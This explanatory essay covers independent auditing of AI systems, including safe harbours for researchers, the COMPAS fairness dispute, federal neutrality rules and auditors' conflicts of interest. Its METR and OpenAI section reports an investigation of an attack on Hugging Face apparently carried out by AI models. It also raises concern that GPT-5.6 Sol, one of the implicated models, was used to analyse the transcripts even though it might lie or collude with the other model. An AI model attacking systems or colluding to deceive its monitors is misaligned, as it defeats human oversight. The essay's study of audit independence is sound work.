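Testing without a company's consent can be legally risky. A website's terms of service may forbid automated queries or false personal details, and a paired test of the résumé model requires invented applicants. The company could also end the monitoring by closing the auditor's accounts. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers who probe AI models risk losing access or facing legal threats.

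A safe harbour would reduce these risks. A legal safe harbour protects good-faith researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one protects them from losing their accounts. Many speakers at an October 2024 workshop supported both, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). One of them, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, said that existing law covers security testing of software but needs to cover bias, discrimination and harmful outputs explicitly. At the time, someone who found a way to break into the insurer's chatbot might have had clearer legal protection than someone who showed that it gave women worse answers.

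Geiger also said that real examples of deterred research would help make the case for legal protection. These are hard to collect because a researcher who drops a project for fear of a lawsuit rarely publishes anything about it. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks that evaluators inside companies also be protected from retaliatory lawsuits.

A safe harbour should not protect a tester who reads other customers' conversations or overloads the service, and someone has to decide who counts as a good-faith researcher. It also would not give an auditor logs or training data. For those, the auditor needs the company's agreement or a legal right of access.

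An auditor also may not always know whom to tell about a problem. The Google DeepMind researcher Nicholas Carlini pointed out at the workshop that a flaw in a model can affect every company that builds on it. An auditor who traced the chatbot's errors to the underlying language model would need to inform its developer as well as the insurer, and other companies' customers might be at risk in the meantime.

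### Which institutions can do this work

A university or charity can afford to monitor a model for unannounced changes, since hourly checks with the methods of Chauvin and colleagues cost less than a dollar a year for each service. Reading hidden layers requires a company's cooperation and powerful computers, unless the model's weights are public. Vadlamani and colleagues argue that no single group sees everything, because outside researchers and users often notice behaviour that internal teams' controlled tests miss.

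Governments can sometimes get access that private auditors can't, but their evaluators may face political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the US government's AI evaluation centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Adan and colleagues studied who controls the resources behind evaluations, using documents from 12 African evaluation projects and from three joint tests by an international network of government AI safety institutes. They distinguished control over an evaluation's design from control over its infrastructure, meaning the computers, data, funding and model access it depends on. Evaluators who controlled only the design never achieved more than partial independence. The sample is small, and the study relied on published records, which may omit some of what each institute did.

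In a 2025 joint test of AI agents led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. The published records do not show Kenya running any of the models. Local evaluators are well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili that others would miss. But if they depend on another institute to run the tests, they can't repeat them on their own when a company updates its model.

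## Is there a neutral standard for an auditor to apply?

An employer that asks for an objective audit of its résumé model could want accurate findings, an auditor with no stake in the result, or neutrality between competing values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* discusses these as separate ideals, and an auditor can meet one and fail another. An auditor with no ties to the vendor can still miscount, and one who counts correctly may rely on the impact ratio, which matters only to someone who already thinks unequal selection rates need explaining.

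According to the encyclopedia, the prospects for a science free of any human perspective are fairly slim. A more modest ideal allows moral and political values to influence which questions researchers study, but not how they gather and assess the evidence. For an auditor, this would mean letting someone else choose what to measure and then measuring it impartially, although that choice can determine the audit's result.

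### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. Officials there used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica then checked which of the defendants were charged with a new crime within two years. The figures below come from its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which counted any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending.

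| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled higher-risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Labelled low-risk, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those labelled higher-risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, because those who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their White counterparts to get a higher-risk label. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS (later renamed equivant), replied that the label meant much the same for both groups, as the last row shows. equivant's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. The two sides also argued about technique, as when ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* objected that the company had smoothed its accuracy curves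 in a way that hid racial differences. But better statistics could not have settled the main disagreement, because both sides' central figures appear in the same table.

There is a good argument for each measure. If a higher-risk label meant a 63% chance of reoffending for one group and 40% for another, a judge would have a reason to treat people with the same label differently by race. But a defendant who was never going to reoffend has done nothing to deserve a greater chance of being labelled dangerous. ProPublica quoted the view that the scores might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's.

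### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the conflict is mathematical. For any group,

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders labelled higher-risk.
- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders labelled low-risk.
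- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of people labelled higher-risk who reoffend.

The formula follows from counting people. In a group of N, the tool correctly labels N × p × (1 − FNR) reoffenders. For each correct label, it gives (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong ones. The false positive rate is the number of wrong labels divided by the N × (1 − p) people who do not reoffend.

Suppose the PPV is 0.6 and the FNR is 0.4 in both groups, but the base rates are 50% and 30%.

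| Per 1,000 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffend and labelled higher-risk | 300 | 180 |
| Do not reoffend but labelled higher-risk | 200 | 120 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

Using a different cut-off for each group could equalise the error rates, but then the higher-risk label would mean something different for each group. If the false positive and false negative rates were both 40% in each group, 60% of the people labelled higher-risk in group A would reoffend, compared with 39% in group B.

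All three rates can match if the groups have equal base rates. They can also match if the tool never wrongly labels anyone higher-risk, since the false positive rate is then zero in both groups. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a parallel result for tools that give probabilities instead of labels. Unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, a score that has the same meaning in both groups can't also have the same average in both groups among reoffenders and among non-reoffenders. The proof also applies to human decision-makers, so replacing COMPAS with a panel of judges would not avoid the problem.

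In Broward County, different base rates account for much of the gap that ProPublica found. If both groups had the same positive predictive value (about 0.61) and false negative rate (about 0.37) as defendants overall, the formula would still give false positive rates of about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for White defendants.

The same thing can happen in hiring. Suppose 50% of the men and 30% of the women who apply are suitable, and the résumé model has the same PPV and FNR as in the worked example. Suitable men and women have the same chance of selection, and the men and women it selects are equally likely to be suitable. Yet the women's impact ratio is 0.6, well below the four-fifths threshold, and unsuitable men are more than twice as likely to be selected as unsuitable women. An auditor could truthfully report any of these as the main finding.

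### Ways around the conflict

The conflict is less serious when base rates are close. With base rates of 32% and 30% in the worked example, the false positive rates would be 19% and 17%. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real datasets in which many models satisfied supposedly incompatible measures to within a small gap. This is consistent with Kleinberg and colleagues' finding that nearly satisfying all three of their conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. Someone still has to decide how large a gap to allow.

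Base rates can also change. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people who adjust their behaviour to the decision rule. In that model, a rule can equalise both error rates and PPV even when the groups face different circumstances. That might help someone designing a rule, but an auditor has to assess decisions already made.

The base rates may be wrong. ProPublica could count only offences that led to a charge and a jail booking, and police may arrest members of one group more often for the same conduct. If true reoffending rates were equal, the formula would no longer require the true error rates to differ, but nobody could calculate those error rates from arrest records. Recruiters' judgements of who is suitable create the same problem for the résumé model.

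### When people disagree about the truth

Checking for hallucinations requires no choice of values when an answer is clearly either supported or unsupported, as with most questions about the insurer's excess or claims deadline. But suppose the policy covers "storm" damage without defining a storm, and the chatbot tells a customer that a 50 mph gust counts. The insurer's claims staff would say no, and a court might say yes. An auditor who treats the staff's manual as ground truth has sided with the insurer on what the policy means.

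Evidence also changes. A chatbot that repeats last year's official health advice may contradict this year's. An auditor can judge the answer by what was known when the chatbot gave it, which is fair to the developer, or by current knowledge, which shows whether people who still rely on the answer are being misled. The auditor needs to state which test it used.

Even experts looking at the same evidence can disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Heather Douglas's study of experiments on whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Experts often disagreed about whether tissue samples were benign or cancerous. Choosing the more cautious classification meant weighing the harm to society of underestimating the risk, so the work involved a value judgment before anyone calculated a cancer rate.

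When people grade a chatbot, the result can also depend on how the auditor combines their grades. Suppose two reviewers read the same 400 answers and each flag 12 as hallucinated, but only six answers appear on both lists. They agree on 388 answers, or 97%. Yet the hallucination rate is 1.5% if both reviewers must flag an answer for it to count, and 4.5% if one flag is enough. An insurer that promised a rate of no more than 3% would pass only under the first rule. A third reviewer could break the ties, but the auditor should choose the rule before seeing the grades.

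### Political neutrality

With political bias, people disagree about values as well as facts. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) defines neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. It argues that nobody can fully achieve this, partly because what looks neutral from one ideological position looks biased from another. It also argues that approximating neutrality is still worthwhile, and proposes eight methods for doing so, which apply to single answers, whole systems or the wider range of systems available.

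The US government requires language models sold to federal agencies to be neutral. President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, set two principles. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) turned them into instructions for agencies. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The stated aim is to give agencies reliable outputs free from ideological bias.

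Vought's memo tells agencies to collect documents from vendors, such as usage policies and summaries of how the model was trained and tested. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics. The memo sets no metric or pass mark for neutrality.

The wording has changed several times since. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* compares two drafts from the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages much federal purchasing. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the final clause, and *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) covers the military's version.

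| Text | What it says about neutrality |
|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | No manipulation in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) |
| Vought's memo, December 2025 | The same rule, without naming DEI |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | Contractors must make commercial efforts to ensure compliance; names DEI |
| GSA draft, June 2026 | Contractors must ensure compliance; no longer names DEI |
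| GSA final clause, October 2026 | Contractors must use "reasonable efforts" to make models factual and objective; the ban on partisan judgements is gone |
| Pentagon guidance, October 2026 | Compliance with the 2025 principles is mandatory |

An auditor could therefore have reached different verdicts on the same model in June and October even if the model's answers had not changed. The final GSA clause also lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses, so a contractor may not know all the criteria when it signs.

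Critics object that the neutrality standard is vague and that the administration gets to interpret it. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, called neutrality an "impossible, vague standard" that the administration could use for its own ideological ends, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The Brennan Center argues in *How Trump’s AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) that the order would in practice make companies conform to the administration's ideology. In *Trump’s Woke AI Efforts Should Focus on the Real Problem*, R Street is sympathetic to the administration's wider AI plan but worries about government overreach. A trade coalition quoted in Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) raises a more practical objection, that contractors supplying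 someone else's model generally can't guarantee its neutrality.

Auditors can measure narrower properties without settling what counts as neutral. *ConsistencyAI* (2025), for example, tests whether models give people from different demographic groups the same facts. An auditor could also request 500 essays in favour of higher taxes and 500 in favour of lower ones. If the model refused 2% of one set and 8% of the other, the six-point gap would be well outside the margin of error of about three points, regardless of the auditor's views on tax.

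But someone has to choose which essays to pair. Essays for and against a tax rise are a reasonable match, but essays arguing that vaccines do and do not cause autism are not, because treating them alike would conflict with truthfulness. Many political arguments mix factual claims with values, so people will disagree about which pairs should be treated alike.

### Auditing against a stated criterion

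One reply to these disputes is that an auditor can determine objectively whether a system meets a stated criterion without deciding whether the criterion is the right one. Financial auditors similarly check accounts against rules that others wrote.

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) develops this idea into what it calls a criterion audit. An independent auditor checks whether a system meets the requirements of a law or other standard, using public criteria specific enough to give an unambiguous answer. The auditor first learns how the system works and is used, then either verifies evidence the company submits or tests the system directly. Direct testing is a better safeguard against rubber-stamping, while reviewing the company's own tests is cheaper for large systems. At least some of the results must be public. The framework comes from people who have audited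 hiring tools in New York, so they have practical knowledge and also a commercial interest in this kind of audit.

Turning a general promise into a criterion might look like this:

| Promise | Criterion that an auditor can check |
|---|---|
| The chatbot is accurate | In a random sample, no more than 3% of answers contradict the policy wording in force that day |
| The résumé model is fair | Among applicants whom two recruiters judge suitable, selection rates for men and women differ by no more than five points |
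| The assistant is politically neutral | Refusal rates on a published list of paired requests differ by no more than two points |

The reply is largely right, because two competent auditors with opposite politics should get the same refusal rates from the same requests, just as ProPublica and Northpointe could agree on the figures for COMPAS. That makes the measurement objective in a useful sense and gives a company something definite to comply with.

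A numerical limit still leaves room for judgement. Suppose the auditor finds 14 hallucinations in 400 answers, a rate of 3.5% with a margin of error of 1.8 points. The insurer fails if it has to show that its rate is within 3%, but passes if the auditor has to show that the rate is higher. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that accepting any hypothesis involves judging how serious a mistake would be. The encyclopedia describes two replies that an auditor could adopt. Richard Jeffrey argued that scientists should report probabilities and leave the decision to others, and Isaac Levi argued that they can follow their profession's agreed standard of proof. For AI audits, the simplest solution is to state in the criterion who bears the burden of proof.

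A more serious objection is that checkable criteria may omit what matters most. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, cite the accounting scholar Michael Power's description of auditing as "an active process of making things auditable". The chatbot criterion above would pass an answer that misled a customer only by omission, and the résumé criterion would carry over any bias in the recruiters' judgements. Verma and colleagues also point out that the field lacks standard metrics and that frameworks for responsible AI contain conflicting principles, so an auditor often has no accepted criterion to adopt.

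### Publishing methods and repeating audits

An auditor who chooses the measure after seeing the data can often choose the verdict too. The auditor should therefore publish its methods in advance, including the measures, groups, cut-offs, source of ground truth, sample size and rule for resolving disagreements between reviewers. It can keep the test questions private and publish only their digital fingerprint. If it has to depart from the plan, it can report the results with and without the change.

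Critics said that ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS should have counted only scores above 7 as high-risk. ProPublica had also included medium scores because, according to Northpointe's own guide, they attract supervisors' interest too. Chouldechova found that significant differences in error rates remained at the higher cut-off, so the choice of cut-off did not create the gap in this case.

She could check because ProPublica had published its data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) also used that data, and identified an important error in how ProPublica built its two-year datasets, which many studies had already used. Outsiders could not examine COMPAS's formula in the same way because it was proprietary.

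Secrecy about methods creates what Power called a "regress of mistrust", in which people who distrust a company have to trust its auditor instead, and then want someone to audit the auditor. A second auditor who can repeat the work reduces that problem and can expose arithmetic mistakes, careless grading and selective reporting. Repeating the audit will not expose a bad criterion, however, if both auditors apply it.

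### What the criteria's author decides

Whoever writes the criteria decides which errors matter most, which groups to compare, whose judgement counts as the truth and how large a gap to tolerate. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". A company that writes its own criteria can choose ones it already meets. Legislators and regulators have a better claim to make these choices for the public, but governments can also write vague or changing standards, as the federal purchasing rules show.

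An auditor can help by showing how each choice would affect people. Chouldechova considers a policy in which defendants labelled higher-risk get a longer sentence. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference between the groups is the extra sentence multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the label added 12 months, the rates that ProPublica found would mean that Black defendants who would not reoffend got sentences about two and a half months longer, on average, than white defendants who would not reoffend. A legislature could weigh that against the disadvantage of a label that means different things for different groups.

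The auditor can also report measures the criteria omit, so that readers who prefer another standard can apply it. If a client wants a certificate that its model contains no "ideological dogma", the auditor can refuse to issue one until the client specifies which answers would fail.

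## Can an auditor be objective when the company pays it or grants it access?

An auditor knows that if it refuses to issue a certificate, the insurer may switch to a firm that asks fewer questions. Even an unpaid auditor needs the insurer's permission to read its logs.

An auditor that depends on a company for payment or access can still grade every answer correctly, but readers of the audit usually can't tell whether it did. It therefore matters how often these ties change auditors' findings, and which arrangements prevent that.

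### How a company can influence its auditor

Suppose the insurer pays the auditor £40,000 a year and has a 90% chance of renewing the contract each year if the reports are favourable. The client is then worth £40,000 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or £400,000, to the auditor over the whole relationship. If an unfavourable report cuts the chance of the next renewal to 50%, it costs the auditor 0.4 × £400,000, or £160,000, on average, which is four times the annual fee.

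The insurer can also get a favourable result from honest auditors. Auditors differ in strictness, for example over whether an answer that misleads only by omission counts as an error. The insurer can ask several firms how they would grade such answers and hire the most lenient. If it controls publication, it can commission several audits and release only the most favourable. If the true hallucination rate is 3% and four auditors each grade 400 answers, the lowest of the four results will average a little over 2%.

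A company can influence an audit just as effectively by controlling its scope. An insurer that knows its chatbot struggles with travel cover can ask for an audit of the chatbot's answers about home insurance. Brundage and colleagues report that AI developers usually give assessors non-public information under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. The developers can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes.

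Auditors' staff may also hope to work for the companies they audit, and an auditor that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism.

Credit ratings provide some evidence that the prospect of future business affects a rater's judgment. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies appeared to have more business at stake.

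### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment that Duflo and colleagues ran on pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Since 1996 the state had required factories with high pollution potential to submit an annual audit. Each plant chose and paid a private firm, which sampled its air and water emissions three times a year and sent a report to the state's pollution regulator.

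Plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while proper sampling at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples. This happened under rules that looked strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certification for a false report.

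Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly chose 233 of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010.

| | Usual rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Who checked the auditor | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning |
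| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, fees of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

The colleges took repeat readings, called back-checks, of the same pollutants at the same points in the plant, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. Near the end of the second year, they also back-checked some plants that were still under the usual rules. The researchers could then compare the pollution auditors reported with the pollution the colleges measured in both groups.

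Under the usual rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the back-checks exceeded it. Auditors placed 73% of their readings just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors' readings showed compliance 29 percentage points more often than the back-checks did. The new rules cut this gap by 23 points, or about 80%.

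Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. The same firm reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, so the improvement didn't depend on replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research centre the researchers are affiliated with, puts the reduction at 28%. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. This result is less certain than the one about auditors, because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group contributed to it. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the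 effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The sample was too small to test the new rules separately, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that they helped. But the researchers argue that the rules depended on one another. Auditors could have taken the higher fee and kept inventing readings if there had been no back-checks, and a reputation for leniency would still have attracted clients if auditors had not been assigned at random.

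Back-checks would be easier for the insurer's chatbot than for a factory, because a logged answer doesn't change between visits. Suppose an auditor grades 400 answers and passes 12 hallucinations that it should have caught. A second auditor who regrades 80 of the answers, chosen at random, has about a 93% chance of seeing at least one of the 12, and at a minute per answer the work takes 80 minutes. One disagreement proves little, since careful reviewers also disagree, but repeated disagreements in the client's favour would be hard to explain as honest error.

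In 2015 Gujarat introduced random assignment across the state. According to J-PAL, software now assigns the auditors, so neither the auditors nor the regulator can choose who audits a plant, and plants pay a fixed cost. The 80% improvement comes from the original experiment, in which auditors also faced back-checks and, in the second year, earned more for accuracy. That experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

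### Bias that auditors don't notice

Auditors' unconscious biases are harder to deter than deliberate fabrication, such as inventing a pollution reading. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) use the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest gradually compromise professionals, often without their realising it.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms five difficult cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company they were judging had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved the accounts 29% of the time and the second group 21%, a difference that was only just statistically significant. No real client or fee was involved,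 and the auditors had reason to be on their guard. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and they had recently come from the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a criminal conviction that the Supreme Court later overturned.

A second experiment tested whether people could put the bias aside when they were rewarded for accuracy. Volunteers advised either the buyer or the seller of a company and then gave the researchers a private estimate of its value. They earned extra money if their estimate was close to the experts' figure of $14 million. Sellers' advisers put the value at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The bias persisted among advisers on a fixed fee, who gained nothing by favouring their clients. Buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but their estimates averaged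 $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

Courtroom experts show a similar pattern. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* describes an experiment in which researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' risk of reoffending. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores than those who believed they were working for the defence. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists* (2013) quotes the largest difference as 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow bell curves, a gap that large means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap.

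The experts showed much more bias on the more subjective of the two scoring tools they used, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* suggests that such bias may arise because experts come to feel part of a team and because they unconsciously give more weight to evidence that supports their side.

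This bias would probably have little effect on judging whether the chatbot stated the right claims deadline, but it could have much more effect on judging whether a vague answer would mislead a customer. Precise grading rules would help. The auditor could also hide the client's identity from the graders by removing company names and mixing the insurer's answers with those of other companies. It could keep the staff who negotiate contracts away from the grading as well.

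These findings also limit what the Gujarat experiment can show about AI audits. Its auditors were mostly misreporting quantities they could measure, so paying them to be accurate gave them a reason to stop. In the valuation experiment, paying for accuracy did not remove the bias.

### HireVue and ORCAA

HireVue sells software that assesses job applicants, partly from recorded video interviews. In 2019, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission about HireVue's use of facial analysis. HireVue then hired ORCAA, an auditing consultancy founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, to examine its assessments for bias.

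ORCAA examined one use of the software, the ready-made assessments that employers give to applicants early in their careers. When HireVue announced the results in January 2021, it quoted the conclusion that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It also said it had stopped using facial analysis in new assessments.

Alex Engler, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, read the audit and objected in *Fast Company* that it did not support such a general claim. The audit had not covered facial analysis or the software's predictions of job performance, the features critics had attacked. An employer who read only the announcement could reasonably have thought ORCAA had cleared the whole product.

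This could happen even if ORCAA did everything right, because the company chose what to submit and described the result more broadly than the audit's scope allowed. A conclusion that a product works "as advertised" also depends on what the company advertised. An auditor can reduce the problem by stating the scope in the same sentence as the conclusion. Its contract can also allow it to correct the client's public statements and require the client to publish the full report alongside them.

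### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

METR charged OpenAI nothing for its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, so the case shows how an auditor's dependence on access can matter even without a fee. The two organisations agreed on terms on 29 July 2026, the day after METR proposed independent investigations of such incidents. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety, conducted the investigation.

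| | What the two sides agreed or did |
|---|---|
| Time on site | OpenAI first offered two days, then invited the investigators back twice, for a total of six |
| Questions | Seven, of which six resembled questions in METR's own proposal and one came from OpenAI |
| Left out | Whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how it arose from training, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation had worked |
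| Data | OpenAI supplied it, and the investigators could ask for more |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but METR could describe the scope and main terms |
| Payment | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |

Besides making redactions, OpenAI limited the investigators' published report to 30 verbatim extracts from the models' reasoning, although their private report to the company had contained more than 100. The investigators paraphrased some of the others. They also changed the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response to OpenAI's comments. According to a statement at the front, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

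The investigators disclosed the limits of their work. Three people could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, do most of the analysis. It missed a large amount of data when preparing one draft chart, and it often adopted the point of view of the model whose transcript it was reading. The investigators found no specific case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying but could not rule it out. They also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had withdrawn from its own researchers as well.

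METR also wrote that it depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that the investigators knew their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They acknowledged that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but stood by their substantive conclusions. They may well be right, although the valuation experiment suggests that people are poor judges of how much their role influences them.

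Critics argued that the team was too small and the questions too narrow, and that using one of the implicated models for the analysis would be unacceptable if the models really were conspiring. Some said the report was not independent at all, because OpenAI could redact whatever it disliked, stop supplying free credits or invite nobody next time, and still get the publicity benefits of an outside investigation. One proposal was to legally require companies to admit investigators after sufficiently serious incidents, with access like that of US transport accident investigators.

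The main argument for accepting such terms is that the public would otherwise have had only OpenAI's own account. OpenAI also let the investigators return after their first two drafts described gaps in the data, and the number of transcripts eventually rose from about 285 to about 1,300. To check whether this collection was complete, the investigators picked 100 random entries from a separate record and tried to trace each to a transcript. They concluded that the transcripts covered the models responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity.

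On balance, accepting these terms seems justified, mainly because METR could disclose them. Readers can give more weight to findings that embarrassed OpenAI than to those that favoured it, because the company's influence would tend to weaken criticism. The exclusion of a topic does not mean the investigators found nothing wrong there. An auditor who could not reveal the terms, or say when a redaction mattered, would have a much weaker case for taking part.

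The free credits are less concerning than a fee of the same size would be, because the investigators spent them on the investigation. But the credits tied the investigators to OpenAI's models, and only OpenAI could raise the limit on how much text those models processed per minute. It eventually raised the limit tenfold. With other funding, the investigators might have had a second company's model repeat part of the analysis, if OpenAI had allowed them to share its transcripts with that model.

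### Whether reputation keeps auditors honest

Auditors often reply that their reputation is worth more than any one client. A firm's certificates would lose their value if people discovered that it had approved a faulty chatbot, so the firm has a commercial reason to be accurate.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *What Does Reputation Buy?*, tested this idea with the Gujarat data. They measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms working under the usual rules, in which plants chose and paid their auditors. Fifteen of the 17 under-reported pollution on average, seven of them by a statistically significant amount. The least accurate firm's readings were about 1.5 standard deviations too low.

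More accurate audit firms seemed to earn more, with fees 12% higher at the 75th percentile of accuracy than at the 25th, though this could be chance because there were only 17 firms. Their clients also faced 22% fewer costly penalties, such as orders to close. Duflo and colleagues suggest that cleaner plants hired accurate auditors to show the regulator that they had little to hide, while dirtier plants chose lenient ones.

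Reputation therefore supported a few good auditors without disciplining the rest, and it supported those few only because someone knew which auditors were good. The head of the regulator told the researchers that his staff could tell them apart. A job applicant who learns that a résumé model "passed an independent audit" can't tell whether the auditor was good, and neither can employers who buy the model, unless someone publishes the auditors' error rates.

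Reputation is also a slow check on auditors. Misled customers and rejected applicants may not discover a mistake for years, if ever, and the auditor could collect many renewal fees in the meantime.

### Whether unpaid researchers are freer

Researchers who accept neither money nor access from a company can choose their own questions and publish without its approval, as ProPublica did with COMPAS. But they seldom see the company's logs, so their estimate of a system's error rate may be less accurate than that of an auditor the company hires.

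Researchers who aren't paid by the company are still paid by someone. A foundation may favour research into the dangers it was set up to address, and a government may have a political interest in the result. A rival AI company could gain from bad news about a competitor. Critics can also have a commercial interest, as did the broadcasters who graded AI assistants that compete with them for audiences. A researcher who finds serious bias will probably get more attention than one who finds none, which gives researchers a reason to keep testing until they find some.

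The proposals for more auditing come partly from people with a stake in it. Contributors to the paper by Brundage and colleagues include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the AI Underwriting Company, all of which assess or insure AI systems. Readers should know this, just as they should know who paid for an audit, though it doesn't make the contributors' arguments wrong.

The Gujarat researchers depended on the regulator for access, yet they reported that its audit system was largely corrupt. They had little reason to soften the finding, because the regulator already believed this and wanted help with reform. Auditors may be similarly free to report what they find at a company that invites them in because it wants to know its errors. But a company that only wants a certificate can word its invitation the same way.

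Publishing methods and data helps people with opposing interests check one another's work on public chatbots, because many people can query them. It helps less when only one auditor has seen the records.

### Comparing the remedies

The evidence for the main remedies varies widely.

| Remedy | Evidence | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Payment from a common pool or the state | Worked in Gujarat with other reforms; a fixed fee alone did not remove bias in the valuation experiment | Someone must raise the money, and state funding can bring political pressure |
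| Assigned auditors | Worked in Gujarat with other reforms | Each auditor must learn an unfamiliar system |
| Re-audits of a random sample | Worked in Gujarat with other reforms; tentative evidence of a separate effect | Extra work, and possible collusion |
| Accreditation | Gujarat already had it when auditors were misreporting | Little use unless someone checks the work |
| Limits on job moves | No direct test in the experiments described here | Shrinks the pool of experts |
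| Disclosure of ties | Some evidence that it can increase bias | Cheap, but leaves readers to work out what to do about it |
| Insurers who bear the losses | Mostly theoretical | Ignores harm that never leads to a claim |

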